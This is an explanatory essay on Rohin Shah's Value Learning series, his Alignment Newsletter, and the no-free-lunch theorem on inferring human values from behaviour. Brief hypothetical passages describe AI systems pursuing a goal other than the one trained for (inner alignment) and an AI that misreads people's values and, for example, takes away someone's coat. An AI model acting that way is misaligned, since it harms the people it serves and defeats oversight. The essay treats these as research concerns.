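# How the 2018 Value Learning Essay Series Influenced Later AI Alignment Research

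## What the series argued and how its influence can be traced

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system work out what people want from evidence, chiefly their behaviour, so that programmers need not specify it all by hand. The Value Learning series is a collection of eighteen essays on the subject. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, assembled it between late 2018 and February 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. In the comments under his opening essay, *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Shah said he would argue that the most far-reaching kind of value learning is "difficult and probably not what we should be aiming for". He then corrected himself, saying he would mostly be adding posts by other people who argued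 for that claim or weaker versions of it.

### The essays and their authors

Shah's contents page, *Value Learning*, lists three parts. The first, "Ambitious Value Learning", has six essays and was complete by 11 November 2018. Shah wrote the first and last essays. Other researchers had already published the middle four elsewhere: Paul Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Stuart Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Jacob Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, and Steinhardt and Owain Evans's *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

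Part two, "Goals vs Utility Functions", consists of four essays by Shah. He says he wrote them because, if it is so hard to give an AI the correct utility function, we should re-examine why anyone thought it needed one. Part three, "Narrow Value Learning", ran from 10 January to 3 February 2019. Shah wrote seven of its eight essays, and Christiano wrote the other, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*.

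Shah wrote thirteen of the eighteen essays. He began each reposted essay in part one with a note that linked to the original and explained how the essay followed from the previous one. Christiano, Armstrong, Steinhardt and Evans had written separately and for different purposes, and Shah's notes turned their essays into successive steps of one argument.

### Utility functions, policies and inverse reinforcement learning

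Most of the argument uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. An agent in some state chooses an action, which leads to a new state with a certain probability. In Steinhardt and Evans's example of a self-driving car, the states are the car's possible positions and orientations, and the actions are the control signals. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent tries to maximise the total. A utility function assigns a number to a whole history, meaning everything that happens from beginning to end. Shah treats the choice between the two as immaterial, provided that rewards may also depend on history. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the agent maximises expected utility, which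 is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) goes the other way: it starts from recorded behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. In the Bayesian version that Steinhardt and Evans describe, the researcher begins with a prior probability P(R) for each candidate reward function R and then weighs the candidates by how well each predicts the actions a₁ to aₙ that the person took in states s₁ to sₙ:

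P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × π_R(a₁ | s₁) × … × π_R(aₙ | sₙ)

Here π_R(a | s) is the probability that someone who wants R would take action a in state s. Specifying this probability requires an assumption about how people's wants lead to actions. The usual assumption is that people choose the best action with some random noise, so that better actions are more likely than worse ones. Much of the first part of the series is about what happens when that assumption is wrong.

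### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Shah defines ambitious value learning as using human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function for an AI to maximise. The function has to capture what humans care about well enough that an AI more capable than humans could maximise it and make the world better than they could. Much work on IRL instead aims to imitate a human demonstrator, and can at best match the demonstrator's performance.

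He offers ambitious value learning as a possible solution to what he calls the specification problem, the problem of *defining* the behaviour we would want from an AI, as opposed to computing it. He therefore assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including records of what a person does when placed in any simulated environment with false memories of the life that led there. These assumptions set aside several practical problems. A real system might act on its utility function before the learning had converged, apply the function in circumstances where it no longer held, or get stuck on a poor solution. But the assumptions also make a negative result more telling. If a complete record of what somebody would do in every circumstance does not reveal what that person values, then collecting more records will not help a real system either.

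Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, doubted in the comments that even this much data would be coherent. He argued that different life experiences would make someone a different person with different values, so there may be no single utility function to find. Shah replied that he did not plan to address the problem in the series. He added that anyone who accepted Dai's view had good reason to think the search for the true human utility function was doomed, along with every other scheme in which an AI optimises an expected utility.

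Narrow value learning is the more modest alternative, which the series defines in two ways. In *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), Shah defines it by domain, as producing the behaviour we want in some limited area, without the expectation that the system will cope with novel circumstances. Christiano defines it by the depth of the goals learned. In his definition, a narrow learner picks up the subgoals and instrumental values a person is pursuing, while an ambitious learner picks up her preferences over very long-term outcomes and could keep pursuing them if she died tomorrow.

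If a woman wants an AI assistant to book her dinners with clients, Shah's definition counts the assistant as doing narrow value learning if it makes bookings she is happy with, however it does so and even if it is useless for other tasks. It might just copy her earlier bookings. Christiano's definition requires it to learn that she wants a quiet table on Friday near the client's hotel and would rather not keep the client waiting, but not what she wants from her career. An ambitious learner would also know her career goals, and might conclude that she would be better off cancelling the dinner and dropping the client.

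The two definitions classify the copying assistant differently. A commenter on Shah's essay noticed that imitation counts as narrow value learning under Shah's definition but seems not to under Christiano's, because an imitator need not represent any goals. Shah replied that he had deliberately overloaded the term, since he thought both definitions described the same thing. He argued that a sufficiently good imitator would have to learn instrumental goals to work well. That is plausible for a very capable imitator, but much less plausible for an assistant that repeats last month's reservations.

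Shah's two terms are not parallel either, as he admitted with some annoyance. He had defined ambitious value learning in terms of the *definition* of good behaviour and narrow value learning in terms of the behaviour itself. Narrow systems also vary in generality, from one that learns what food somebody likes to one that works out a person's life goals and helps achieve them. When the domain is every possible input, narrow value learning amounts to ambitious value learning plus some method of producing the behaviour in practice.

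### The argument for a perfect utility function, and the replies

Why would anyone attempt something as hard as ambitious value learning? At the end of the series Shah set out the reasoning that makes it look unavoidable. It has four steps:

1. People cannot exploit an agent much more intelligent than they are, because it could find any weakness that they could find, and repair it.
2. An agent that nobody can exploit must look, to the people observing it, like a maximiser of expected utility.
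3. By Goodhart's law (a measure stops tracking what we care about once somebody optimises for it), even a slightly wrong utility function can lead to catastrophe when such an agent maximises it.
4. The human utility function is complex and fragile, so it is difficult to get right.

If the claims about exploitation hold, mathematics determines every feature of a superintelligent AI except its utility function, so designers can influence only that function. Goodhart's law and the fragility of human values make that function very hard to get right. Part one of the series assumes all this and examines whether data on human behaviour could supply the function. Part two re-examines the claim that a superintelligent AI must be a utility maximiser.

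The central difficulty in the series is what Christiano calls the "easy" goal inference problem. Given unlimited computation and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, the task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He regards this problem as wide open. A perfectly accurate model of a person only allows an AI to mimic that person. To do better, the AI has to know which parts of the person's behaviour to keep and which to discard as error, and the record of behaviour does not include those labels. Shah calls the assumption that separates the two a mistake model, and Christiano describes the error model as "the main affair".

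He grants that crude error models have been good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one point to another, where people act more or less rationally, but he doubts that they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. Ordinary machine learning cannot find a better error model, because it selects for accurate prediction, and a model can predict people's decisions accurately without identifying which ones were good. Asking what the brain is "really" optimising does not help either, because he suggests that the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not the objective researchers want to infer.

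Armstrong's essay shows that a system cannot learn people's mistakes and values together without further assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) had already set out this result formally. The designer must therefore write some assumptions down, and they will probably be false, since people are complicated. Steinhardt explains the resulting problem, misspecification, in which no setting of a model's parameters matches the true distribution of the data. If a straight line is fitted to points on a curve, for example, its slope depends on which stretch of the curve was sampled. More points from the same stretch will not fix this, unlike overfitting, where the data are too few for the complexity of the model. Value learning is particularly vulnerable to misspecification because values are never part of the data,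 so a false model can predict what people do quite well and still be wrong about what they want.

Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who walks to a café without knowing it has closed. A system that assumes people have full information infers that she wanted a walk, when she wanted a drink. In their worked example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of writing and leaves it until the last day. They set how unpleasant the work was at 1 and used Bayesian inference to estimate how much she valued finishing. One model assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished on the last day, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to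 give the present too much weight relative to the near future, and never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. This is a toy example, and the second model works because Steinhardt and Evans knew which quirk to allow for, whereas no one has a complete list of real people's quirks.

They also warn about long-term plans. If someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100, a model in which she simply enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes the goal but has a small detail wrong could easily score lower. Training for predictive accuracy would then favour the first model, which is badly wrong about her values.

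In *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018), Shah left open the possibility that ambitious value learning could work, and listed ways one might still get a utility function that was good enough, if not the true one. One could accept a mistake model that is slightly wrong, study how the brain plans as well as what the person does, or assume that what people say and what they do should mostly agree. One could also have the AI optimise less hard, so that errors in the function do less harm.

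He was firmer that uncertainty alone does not remove the problem. Suppose an AI assigns probabilities p₁ to pₖ to candidate utility functions U₁ to Uₖ. Once it has all the evidence it will ever get, it maximises the average p₁U₁ + … + pₖUₖ. That average is itself a single utility function, and if the mistake model behind the probabilities was false, the average will be wrong too. Shah noted that most researchers did not regard uncertainty as an answer to this problem and valued it for other reasons.

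In an exchange of comments with Wei Dai, Shah applied the idea of a mistake model to a proposal that never mentions one. Dai had suggested that an AI first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and only later learn those values from the lives they prefer. Shah read this as assuming that people may be mistaken in anything they do except when they talk about how they want their lives to go. He thought this was better than most such assumptions, though possibly still false. Dai found this reading a bit of a stretch, since he thought he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go. Shah agreed that the assumption was incorrect but said we might still end up close enough to get a great future. He presented the mistake-model view as one useful way, among several, of looking at a proposal.

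Part two challenges the second of the four steps. Shah argues that almost nothing follows from calling an agent an expected utility maximiser, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that scores whatever the agent actually does above everything else. A pocket calculator also fits the description, but knowing this does not help anyone predict what it will do when hit with a hammer. Shah still thought that people would probably build AI systems that pursue goals, and that such systems could be dangerous in the familiar ways. But if AI will have goals because people build it that way, not because a theorem requires it, then people could try to build something else. Other researchers later disputed his reading of these coherence arguments.

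That widened the choice of designs, and Shah closed by naming several. An AI could be corrigible, in the broad sense of trying to do what we want and keeping people informed and in charge. It could learn human norms and follow them while carrying out a task. An ecosystem of separate AI services that keep one another in check could take the place of a single agent, an idea known as Comprehensive AI Services. Or systems could learn people's instrumental goals in particular domains and serve as components of larger systems that speed up progress and improve decisions. These approaches would also let designers influence both the machine and the people supervising it, who could learn to give feedback that leads to good behaviour.

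He thought two of the ideas applied well beyond value learning. The first was that an AI needs a continuing supply of information from people, or from something that shares their values, to produce good outcomes over the long run. The second was that every such AI must interpret that information somehow, so one can ask what any alignment proposal assumes about the feedback the AI receives.

Shah asked readers to treat the strong claims in his closing essay as his impressions rather than his beliefs. He guessed that many researchers would disagree with the claims or their strength, but said he did not know what their arguments would be. This label seems at odds with his confidence about the coherence arguments. He was nearly as sure that they were uninformative as he would be of a theorem, and almost all his remaining doubt came from the fact that smart people disagreed.

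### Evidence of influence

A later researcher may have taken an idea from the series or from one of the older essays it includes, or may have had the same idea independently. Citations or links, the researcher's own testimony, borrowed vocabulary, and timing help to tell these cases apart.

Citations and links are the easiest evidence to check, but also the easiest to overcount. GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the forum, lists just over fifty posts and comments, the latest from May 2024, that link to *What is ambitious value learning?* Six of them are other essays in the series, and nine are issues of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah's own digest of research. A link is better evidence of influence when it shows how the reader understood the series. Garriga Alonso (2019), in *Ambitious Value Learning*, announced a meeting of a Cambridge reading group for 13 February 2019, ten days after the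 last essay came out, and told participants to read the first part beforehand. He described ambitious value learning as the "traditional" research agenda in AI safety, and Shah as challenging it. The announcement shows that people outside Shah's circle at Berkeley were reading the series soon after it was published, but not whether anyone at the meeting changed what they worked on.

Testimony is evidence of influence when it comes from the person influenced. The moderator who later promoted Shah's closing essay on the forum wrote that the series had changed their thinking about alignment quite a bit, though they did not agree with all of it. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Inverse reinforcement learning and the state of AI alignment with Rohin Shah* covers the role of systematic bias in IRL and directs listeners to the series. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Leads Q&A on the Value Learning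 Sequence* records a session he held for the AI Safety Reading Group in May 2019. The interview and the session are good evidence that Shah spread the ideas, but they do not show who took them up.

Shared vocabulary suggests influence when the phrase is distinctive. *New year, new research agenda post*, a later plan for modelling human preferences well enough to write the model down, describes its ambition as mostly, though not entirely, parallel to "ambitious value learning", and puts the phrase in quotation marks. But the term could equally have come from Shah or from Christiano, who used it in the title of an essay that Shah only reposted.

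Publication dates rule out influence more often than they confirm it. The series cannot have shaped a paper from 2017, but the date of a 2020 paper is, by itself, very little evidence of influence.

The main confound is that the reposted essays were also available outside the series, both before it and alongside it. Arbital, a site for explanatory writing, has its own copies of *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* and *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. Armstrong's essay has a separate posting, which he also put on LessWrong, the forum's larger sister site, and its central result was in his paper with Mindermann about ten months before Shah's first essay. When a commenter under the series copy took Armstrong to be rejecting IRL, he linked to his research agenda and presented it as a response to his own theorem, saying that he had obtained a big impossibility result and now wanted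 to get around it.

Even a direct link to the series may not be evidence of its influence. An audio recording of Christiano's essay lists the Alignment Forum copy, which includes Shah's note, as the "original article", but credits only Christiano. A count of links would include this one, although Shah may have contributed nothing to the recording beyond a convenient web page. The case for influence is stronger where a later author uses something Shah himself supplied: his definitions, his ordering of the borrowed essays, his habit of asking what mistake model any proposal relies on, or the arguments of part two.

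## The Alignment Newsletter and the framing of the field

While assembling the series, Shah also edited the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly email that summarised new research on AI alignment and gave his opinion of it. It ran to 173 issues between April 2018 and July 2022. Researchers who never read the eighteen essays may still have gradually picked up Shah's vocabulary from the newsletter.

### How the newsletter worked

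The newsletter began inside CHAI. As Shah recalls in his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), someone at a seminar suggested that members take turns finding new papers for one another. He already had a system for this and volunteered to do it alone. He circulated issues internally for a little under two months, then sent the first public one on 9 April 2018.

Entries summarised papers or blog posts, and many ended with a paragraph labelled "Rohin's opinion". Shah grouped them by topic and put the ones he most wanted researchers to read under "Highlights". He thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature, because authors tend to believe their own work is important and readers benefit from hearing from someone who had no part in it. But he kept strong criticism out of the public version because he did not want to alienate people, and he expected that about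 nine times in ten he would have a higher opinion of a piece of work after talking to its authors. CHAI members received a private version that included the criticism.

A script generated each email from a spreadsheet, and Shah also published a version of the spreadsheet. He asked people to think of him as maintaining this database and, secondarily, sending out a weekly list of changes. He advised them to search the database when they found an interesting paper, and to read his summary and opinion before deciding whether to read the paper. Anyone who followed this advice would often read Shah's account of a paper before the paper itself.

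Other people wrote some of the summaries. Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks joined in autumn 2018. A year later, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reported eight active summarisers, all of whom could choose to be paid. By the time of Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), more than half of his nine contributors had stopped writing, and he was again producing most of the content.

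The newsletter had 889 subscribers in April 2019 and 2,443 two years later. Its entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, puts the figure above 2,600 by early 2022. Most subscribers cannot have been alignment researchers. Shah estimated in 2019 that if most researchers working on AI safety, strategy and policy had signed up, they would account for only 100 to 200 of the 889. He looked at 25 random subscribers to see who the others were. Four belonged to the community concerned with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), six were researchers with no obvious public interest in the subject, and he could not easily trace five.

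### The series in the newsletter's pages

Shah announced the series on 5 November 2018, in *Alignment Newsletter #31*, when the list had just under 700 subscribers. The Alignment Forum was launching with three sets of essays, on value learning, embedded agency (agents that are part of the world they act in), and iterated amplification (Christiano's proposal for building up an AI's abilities in steps while keeping it aligned). Shah expected to want to highlight every essay, so he gave each set its own heading and told readers to treat everything under it as highlighted.

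Shah's summaries, like his notes in the series, connected the borrowed essays to one another. He introduced Christiano's essay on goal inference as a concrete way of thinking about ambitious value learning. He said that Armstrong's essay "formalizes the thinking in the previous post", meaning Christiano's, which came first only because Shah had put the essays in that order.

None of the entries on the series included an opinion, although Shah gave one on each of the embedded agency essays in the same issue. He later wrote that he worried about the lack of a fresh perspective on his own posts and saw no easy solution. His posts therefore lacked the newsletter's main safeguard against authors overrating their work.

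By early 2019 he was using the case against ambitious value learning as a standard of comparison. In *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, an issue that also covered two essays from part three, he summarised Christiano on reward engineering, which means designing feedback so that an AI that learns to score well also behaves well. Christiano assumes that the overseer giving the feedback is smarter than the AI, perhaps with the help of other AI tools. The overseer could score the AI's actions directly, the AI could imitate the overseer, or the AI could use IRL to infer what the overseer wants.

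With both imitation and IRL, the AI may be unable to do what the smarter overseer does, and when it tries and fails, it ends up in situations its training did not cover. Shah thought this argument was stronger than the ones against ambitious value learning because it works even if the overseer is smarter than the AI, which cannot be assumed in ambitious value learning. He concluded that direct supervision was the most promising approach.

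Shah put a link to issue 31 next to the words "ambitious value learning". He did the same in his summary of *Following human norms*, where he called norm-following a weaker standard than ambitious value learning. By April he had a tag that inserted links to old entries automatically. These cross-references are documented uses of the series, but in all of them Shah is citing himself.

In October 2019 Shah devoted a special issue to *Human Compatible*, the new book by Stuart Russell, who heads CHAI. Russell proposes that machines should start out uncertain about people's preferences and learn them from people's behaviour. Shah warned that he had substantially reorganised the book for readers who already knew the field, but his summary mostly keeps Russell's terms, such as the "gorilla problem" of whether people can stay in charge of machines more intelligent than they are. Shah's categories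 appear afterwards, in his signed opinion and his notes on related papers.

Shah agreed with much of Russell's book, but not with the impression it gave that AI safety is simply a matter of having machines optimise the right objective. A system produced by learning alone might pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on, a problem known as inner alignment. Russell's approach also needs a model of how preferences produce behaviour, and Shah thought this sounded "extremely hard to get completely right". He allowed that an uncertain machine might let people switch it off and correct the model as errors came up, but he was not convinced this would be enough.

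Shah's note on an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, is the most similar to the series. Yudkowsky had argued, as Shah did in the series, that uncertainty about the reward function stops helping once the machine has learned all it can. Shah wrote that this matters only if the machine's beliefs are wrong by then. The usual worry is that the machine's prior never included the true reward function. Shah added that the observation model, which does the same job as a mistake model in the series, could be wrong instead. He said he was not sure whether Yudkowsky had meant to include this.

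Some of this thinking came from elsewhere. In the same issue, Shah credited a paper on inverse reward design by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues with first making him compare the information a human input contains with what a system assumes it contains. This idea is very close to the series' closing message that every AI has to interpret what people tell it in some way.

### The review of 2018 and 2019

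Shah's most complete overview of the field is his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020). He estimated that he had about 500 articles to choose from, and he linked to more than 300. The review begins with arguments about whether AI is dangerous, then covers agency and optimisation, value learning, robustness, and methods for supervising systems more capable than people. It goes on to interpretability, limits on an AI's impact, forecasting and other subjects. It places intent alignment, the aim of having an AI try to do what we want, under robustness.

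He saw the field as a graph with lines joining related articles, and chose the order that showed the connections most salient to him. He said the order did not reflect importance.

Those connections form an argument. He restates the series' doubts about utility maximisers near the start, and its doubts about mistake models in the section on value learning. In the section on robustness, he says that instead of trying to prevent every mistake, we could try only to ensure that the AI is always trying to do what we want, which avoids many of the pitfalls of designing the right utility function. Building a corrigible AI would be one way to do this. Ensuring that it always stays corrigible may require an adversary that searches for lapses, and the adversary should be more capable than the AI it tests. This requirement leads to the methods for supervising very capable systems.

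The series follows much the same order, with value learning first and the doubts about utility functions second. A researcher who still hoped to find the right utility function might have arranged the same articles quite differently, presenting corrigibility and human oversight as temporary protection while value learning matured.

Two of Shah's conventions make it hard to tell how much of this comes from the series. He left authors and organisations out of the text, and suggested that readers judge the arguments without knowing who had made them. He also gave the year of any link from before 2018, except for articles reposted in an Alignment Forum sequence, so an old essay he had reposted there would look like new work.

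The meaning of ambitious value learning also shifted. In 2018 the term included the search for a function that was good enough. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* describes it as identifying "the one true utility function", and puts "an adequate utility function" under a separate heading. The narrower definition makes it easier to say that ambitious value learning is hard, but that conclusion no longer counts against people looking for an approximation, including Armstrong, whose agenda Shah discusses under the second heading.

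Shah set out to describe other people's views in a way they would accept, and to put his own in italics. His first-person remarks tend to favour the direction of the series. He did not agree that the core pieces of the agenda for an adequate utility function had to be solved before anyone built powerful AI. He reported the objection that corrigibility is an unnatural way of thinking that machine learning is unlikely to produce, but added that he did "not feel the force of this intuition". But he also acknowledged that nobody had proved that a preference for simple explanations cannot separate beliefs from values, and that people are quite good at learning one another's values.

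A commenter asked Shah why it would be catastrophic for an AI to mistake human error for human values, since such an AI would just go on making human mistakes. Shah agreed that this would amount to imitation, and said that people who call value learning hard are worried about how to do *better* than humans. He also suggested that if people judge results better than they produce them, an AI trained on their judgements instead of their demonstrations could outperform them. The series' central difficulty therefore applies more to systems that learn from what people do than to systems that learn from what people approve of.

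### How far it shaped the field

Readers depended on the newsletter for news. One commented on the *One Year Retrospective* that they did not know how they would find all the new papers without the newsletter. Another, commenting on the EA Forum version of the post, called the newsletter "a pretty prominent clearinghouse" for academic alignment research. It is much harder to show that it changed what readers believed.

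Shah considered this risk in 2019. Nearly everyone in the field was reading the newsletter, he wrote, so they might all pick up a belief from it and then grow overconfident because everyone around them shared it. He doubted that this could happen with a minor point, but thought it might with a big idea that he repeated often. The most salient example he could think of was his own opposition to "the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm", broadly the expectation of a superintelligent agent that relentlessly pursues a fixed goal. Part two of the series challenges an important part of the case for that view. Yet Shah observed that after a year of issues, the paradigm still seemed quite prevalent among researchers.

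His views were changing at the time. He wrote in the *Three Year Retrospective* that they had settled shortly after April 2019, and that until then they had probably felt as if they changed wildly every couple of months. He still stood by an interview he gave in August 2019, but doubted that at that point he would have endorsed one from a year earlier. He finished the series in February 2019, before his views settled. The framework behind the later issues may draw heavily on the series, but it is not identical to it.

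Once his views had settled, he covered fewer articles and chose them partly by how well they agreed with his understanding of alignment. He told readers that other researchers would pick quite a different set, and that the newsletter was no longer as good for an overview of the field. He thought incremental progress on learning from human feedback, for instance, could be very important without being something alignment researchers needed to hear about.

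Tan Zhi-Xuan, a doctoral student in computational cognitive science, nonetheless based a description of the field partly on the work that the newsletter highlighted and the Alignment Forum discussed. The description was part of a talk arguing that alignment research needed a wider range of philosophical ideas. Shah replied that the highlights were things he thought researchers should read, and depended on what he did and did not understand. He still considered using them a fair way to find out what the alignment community thought about, but said it would make the community look more parochial than it was. He added that a description based on what Russell thought important would be very different. Zhi-Xuan agreed, and said that CHAI's list of publications showed more of the variety they wanted to see.

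The exchange shows that at least one careful reader treated Shah's selection as a sample of the field. It also contains evidence that his framing had not prevailed. Shah took Zhi-Xuan to believe that a superintelligent AI will optimise for something, so researchers must define "the good" for it. Shah himself thought they needed a general way of building systems that carry out particular tasks as people intended, which does not require such a definition. He added that his view might not be the majority one, and that the view he attributed to Zhi-Xuan was probably more common among alignment researchers. Zhi-Xuan did not accept the attribution. But if Shah was right about other researchers, two years or more of the newsletter had not persuaded most of them. His estimate was only an impression, as was his remark about the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm, though he had no obvious reason to understate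 his success.

The subscriber figures do not show whether readers believed or remembered Shah's descriptions of papers. In 2021 about 39 per cent of subscribers opened a typical issue and about 4 per cent clicked on a link, so roughly one in ten of those who opened it went on to an original source. Shah thought that his fuller summaries might have made clicking less necessary. If so, many people knew a paper mainly through his description of it. In the first year, apart from one colleague's comments, he received feedback on the content only about once every three or four weeks. He did not know whether readers agreed with him, already thought the same, or only used the newsletter to find papers. Two years later he was just as uncertain about its impact.

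After a long gap, Shah sent out issue 172, and the Alignment Newsletter Podcast released the audio version on 5 July 2022. He explained that he had been very busy and a bit tired of writing the newsletter. He meant to start again but would not promise a weekly issue. Issue 173, the last, covered language models from DeepMind, where he now worked. Its audio version came out on 21 July.

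## The no-free-lunch theorem and research on reward identifiability

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal both a person's values and her mistakes. Their proof is part of a wider body of mathematical work on identifiability, the question of whether unlimited data of some kind would single out one reward function. Most of that work concerns an easier problem, in which the researcher already knows how the person turns wants into actions.

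### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person with two functions. The reward function R scores each action in each state. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's reasoning, habits and biases. An observer sees neither function. To rule out missing data as a problem, they assume the observer knows the person's whole policy π, including what she would do in situations she never encounters. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π, and the observer has to choose among the compatible pairs.

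Suppose a woman says she wants to be healthy and eats cake every afternoon. Many pairs fit her behaviour, including these four:

| Reading | Planner | Reward function | What an AI maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Picks the action with the highest reward | Cake scores 1, no cake scores 0 | Bring her cake |
| Anti-rational | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Cake scores −1, no cake scores 0 | Keep cake away from her |
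| Indifferent | Eats cake whatever the reward function is | Everything scores 0 | Anything at all |
| Weak-willed | Gives later effects a quarter of their proper weight | Cake gives 1 in pleasure now and costs 3 in health later | Help her give up cake |

In the weak-willed reading, the health harm of 3 feels like 0.75 when she decides, so cake seems worth 0.25 although its true value is −2. She also chooses cake under the other three planners. Her statement about health does not show which reading is right, because speaking is also an action and each reading can explain it. For example, a rational person who loves cake might say it to please her doctor.

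Most people would choose the weak-willed reading because they assume that she meant what she said and that eating the cake was a lapse. That assumption doesn't come from the evidence. The anti-rational reading also implies that she doesn't want the cake, but if she wears a coat in cold weather, an AI acting on that reading would conclude that she doesn't want the coat and take it away.

The theorem generalises the example. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's claim that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts about what is.

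Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result, after theorems showing that no optimisation method beats the others across all possible problems. They also use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to quantify the possible harm as regret, the difference between the best return available under a reward function and the return a given policy achieves. If the largest possible regret is 10, any policy the AI follows has a regret of at least 5 under some reward function that the AI cannot rule out. One NeurIPS reviewer thought this part of the paper added little to the 2017 theorem and advised the pair to emphasise their results on simplicity.

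### Whether simplicity can pick out the right pair

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the rule does not help here. They measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

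The measure depends on the programming language. Switching between two languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. For example, someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the true pair. The result therefore covers only "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can perform basic operations such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a reward function's sign.

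A short program can take the simplest compatible pair and apply its planner to its reward function to obtain π. Another short program can turn π into the indifferent planner and attach a reward of zero. The indifferent pair is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest pair. Similar steps produce a rational pair, whose reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and the corresponding anti-rational pair.

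Reversing signs causes a further problem. If p(R) = π, then a planner that flips the sign of its reward function and then applies p produces π from −R. This new pair is about as simple as the original, but it treats everything the person wants as something she wants to avoid.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair, the one people would regard as reasonable, is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue for this informally but do not prove it. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Participants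 in a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, differed over the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A pair that settles all these questions should contain a lot of information that the policy does not. Attempts to find a simple account of human rationality have also failed for thousands of years, which is some evidence that there isn't one.

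Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the indifferent pair almost as simple as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the standard degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent in half the states and rational in the rest.

Shah was more cautious in his note introducing Armstrong's essay in the series. He warned that the proof was specific to Kolmogorov complexity and did not clearly extend to regularisation, the techniques used in machine learning to discourage needlessly complicated models, though he thought the result suggested that regularisation would fail too.

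A critic on the Alignment Forum later argued that Armstrong and Mindermann had not ruled out the possibility that Occam's razor was sufficient, although the critic did not believe that it was. Every degenerate pair contains the policy. If the shortest way to produce the policy is to apply the intended planner to the intended reward function, then each degenerate pair contains the intended pair plus a few extra instructions, and a search that starts with the shortest programs will find the intended pair first. The arguments about bias show that the intended pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. Armstrong and Mindermann needed to show that the pair was more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour, and the critic thought they had not.

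Armstrong answered that the intended pair specifies how biased the person is in each state, as well as what she does. Its program must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that yields both the behaviour and the biases. That program is longer than the shortest one for the behaviour alone, unless there is a simple way to compute the biases from the behaviour, and nobody has found one. The critic replied that this assumed the point in dispute, because if the intended pair is the shortest program for the behaviour, the biases add nothing to its length.

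Another participant argued that if many pairs are about as simple as the correct one, the correct one is unlikely to be the simplest. The critic thought this ignored the difference between similar and equal complexity, since most of the other pairs might be the correct one with an unnecessary complication added.

The critic also compared the problem to physics, noting that one can split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in degenerate ways, yet scientists still trust simplicity to find the right laws. Armstrong answered, as he also did in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, that choosing wrongly has different consequences in the two cases. He imagined a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist could use either theory because they make the same predictions. But two accounts of someone's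 preferences can agree on everything she will do and still lead to vastly different outcomes if an AI maximises them.

A commenter on that post gave the example of a woman who drinks coffee every day. An AI might conclude that she would rather not need coffee and that drinking it is a mistake. With a different model of her irrationality, the AI might conclude that she is making a mistake by not taking heroin, since she would act as if she wanted heroin once she had tried it.

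The critic's argument weakens the result about reversed signs. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability, so a pair that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely. Two pairs can therefore have "comparable" complexity while the prior strongly favours one of them. But the prior may favour the wrong one, and behavioural data could never correct the mistake, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. Relying on Occam's razor would therefore mean making an assumption about people that nobody could test by watching them.

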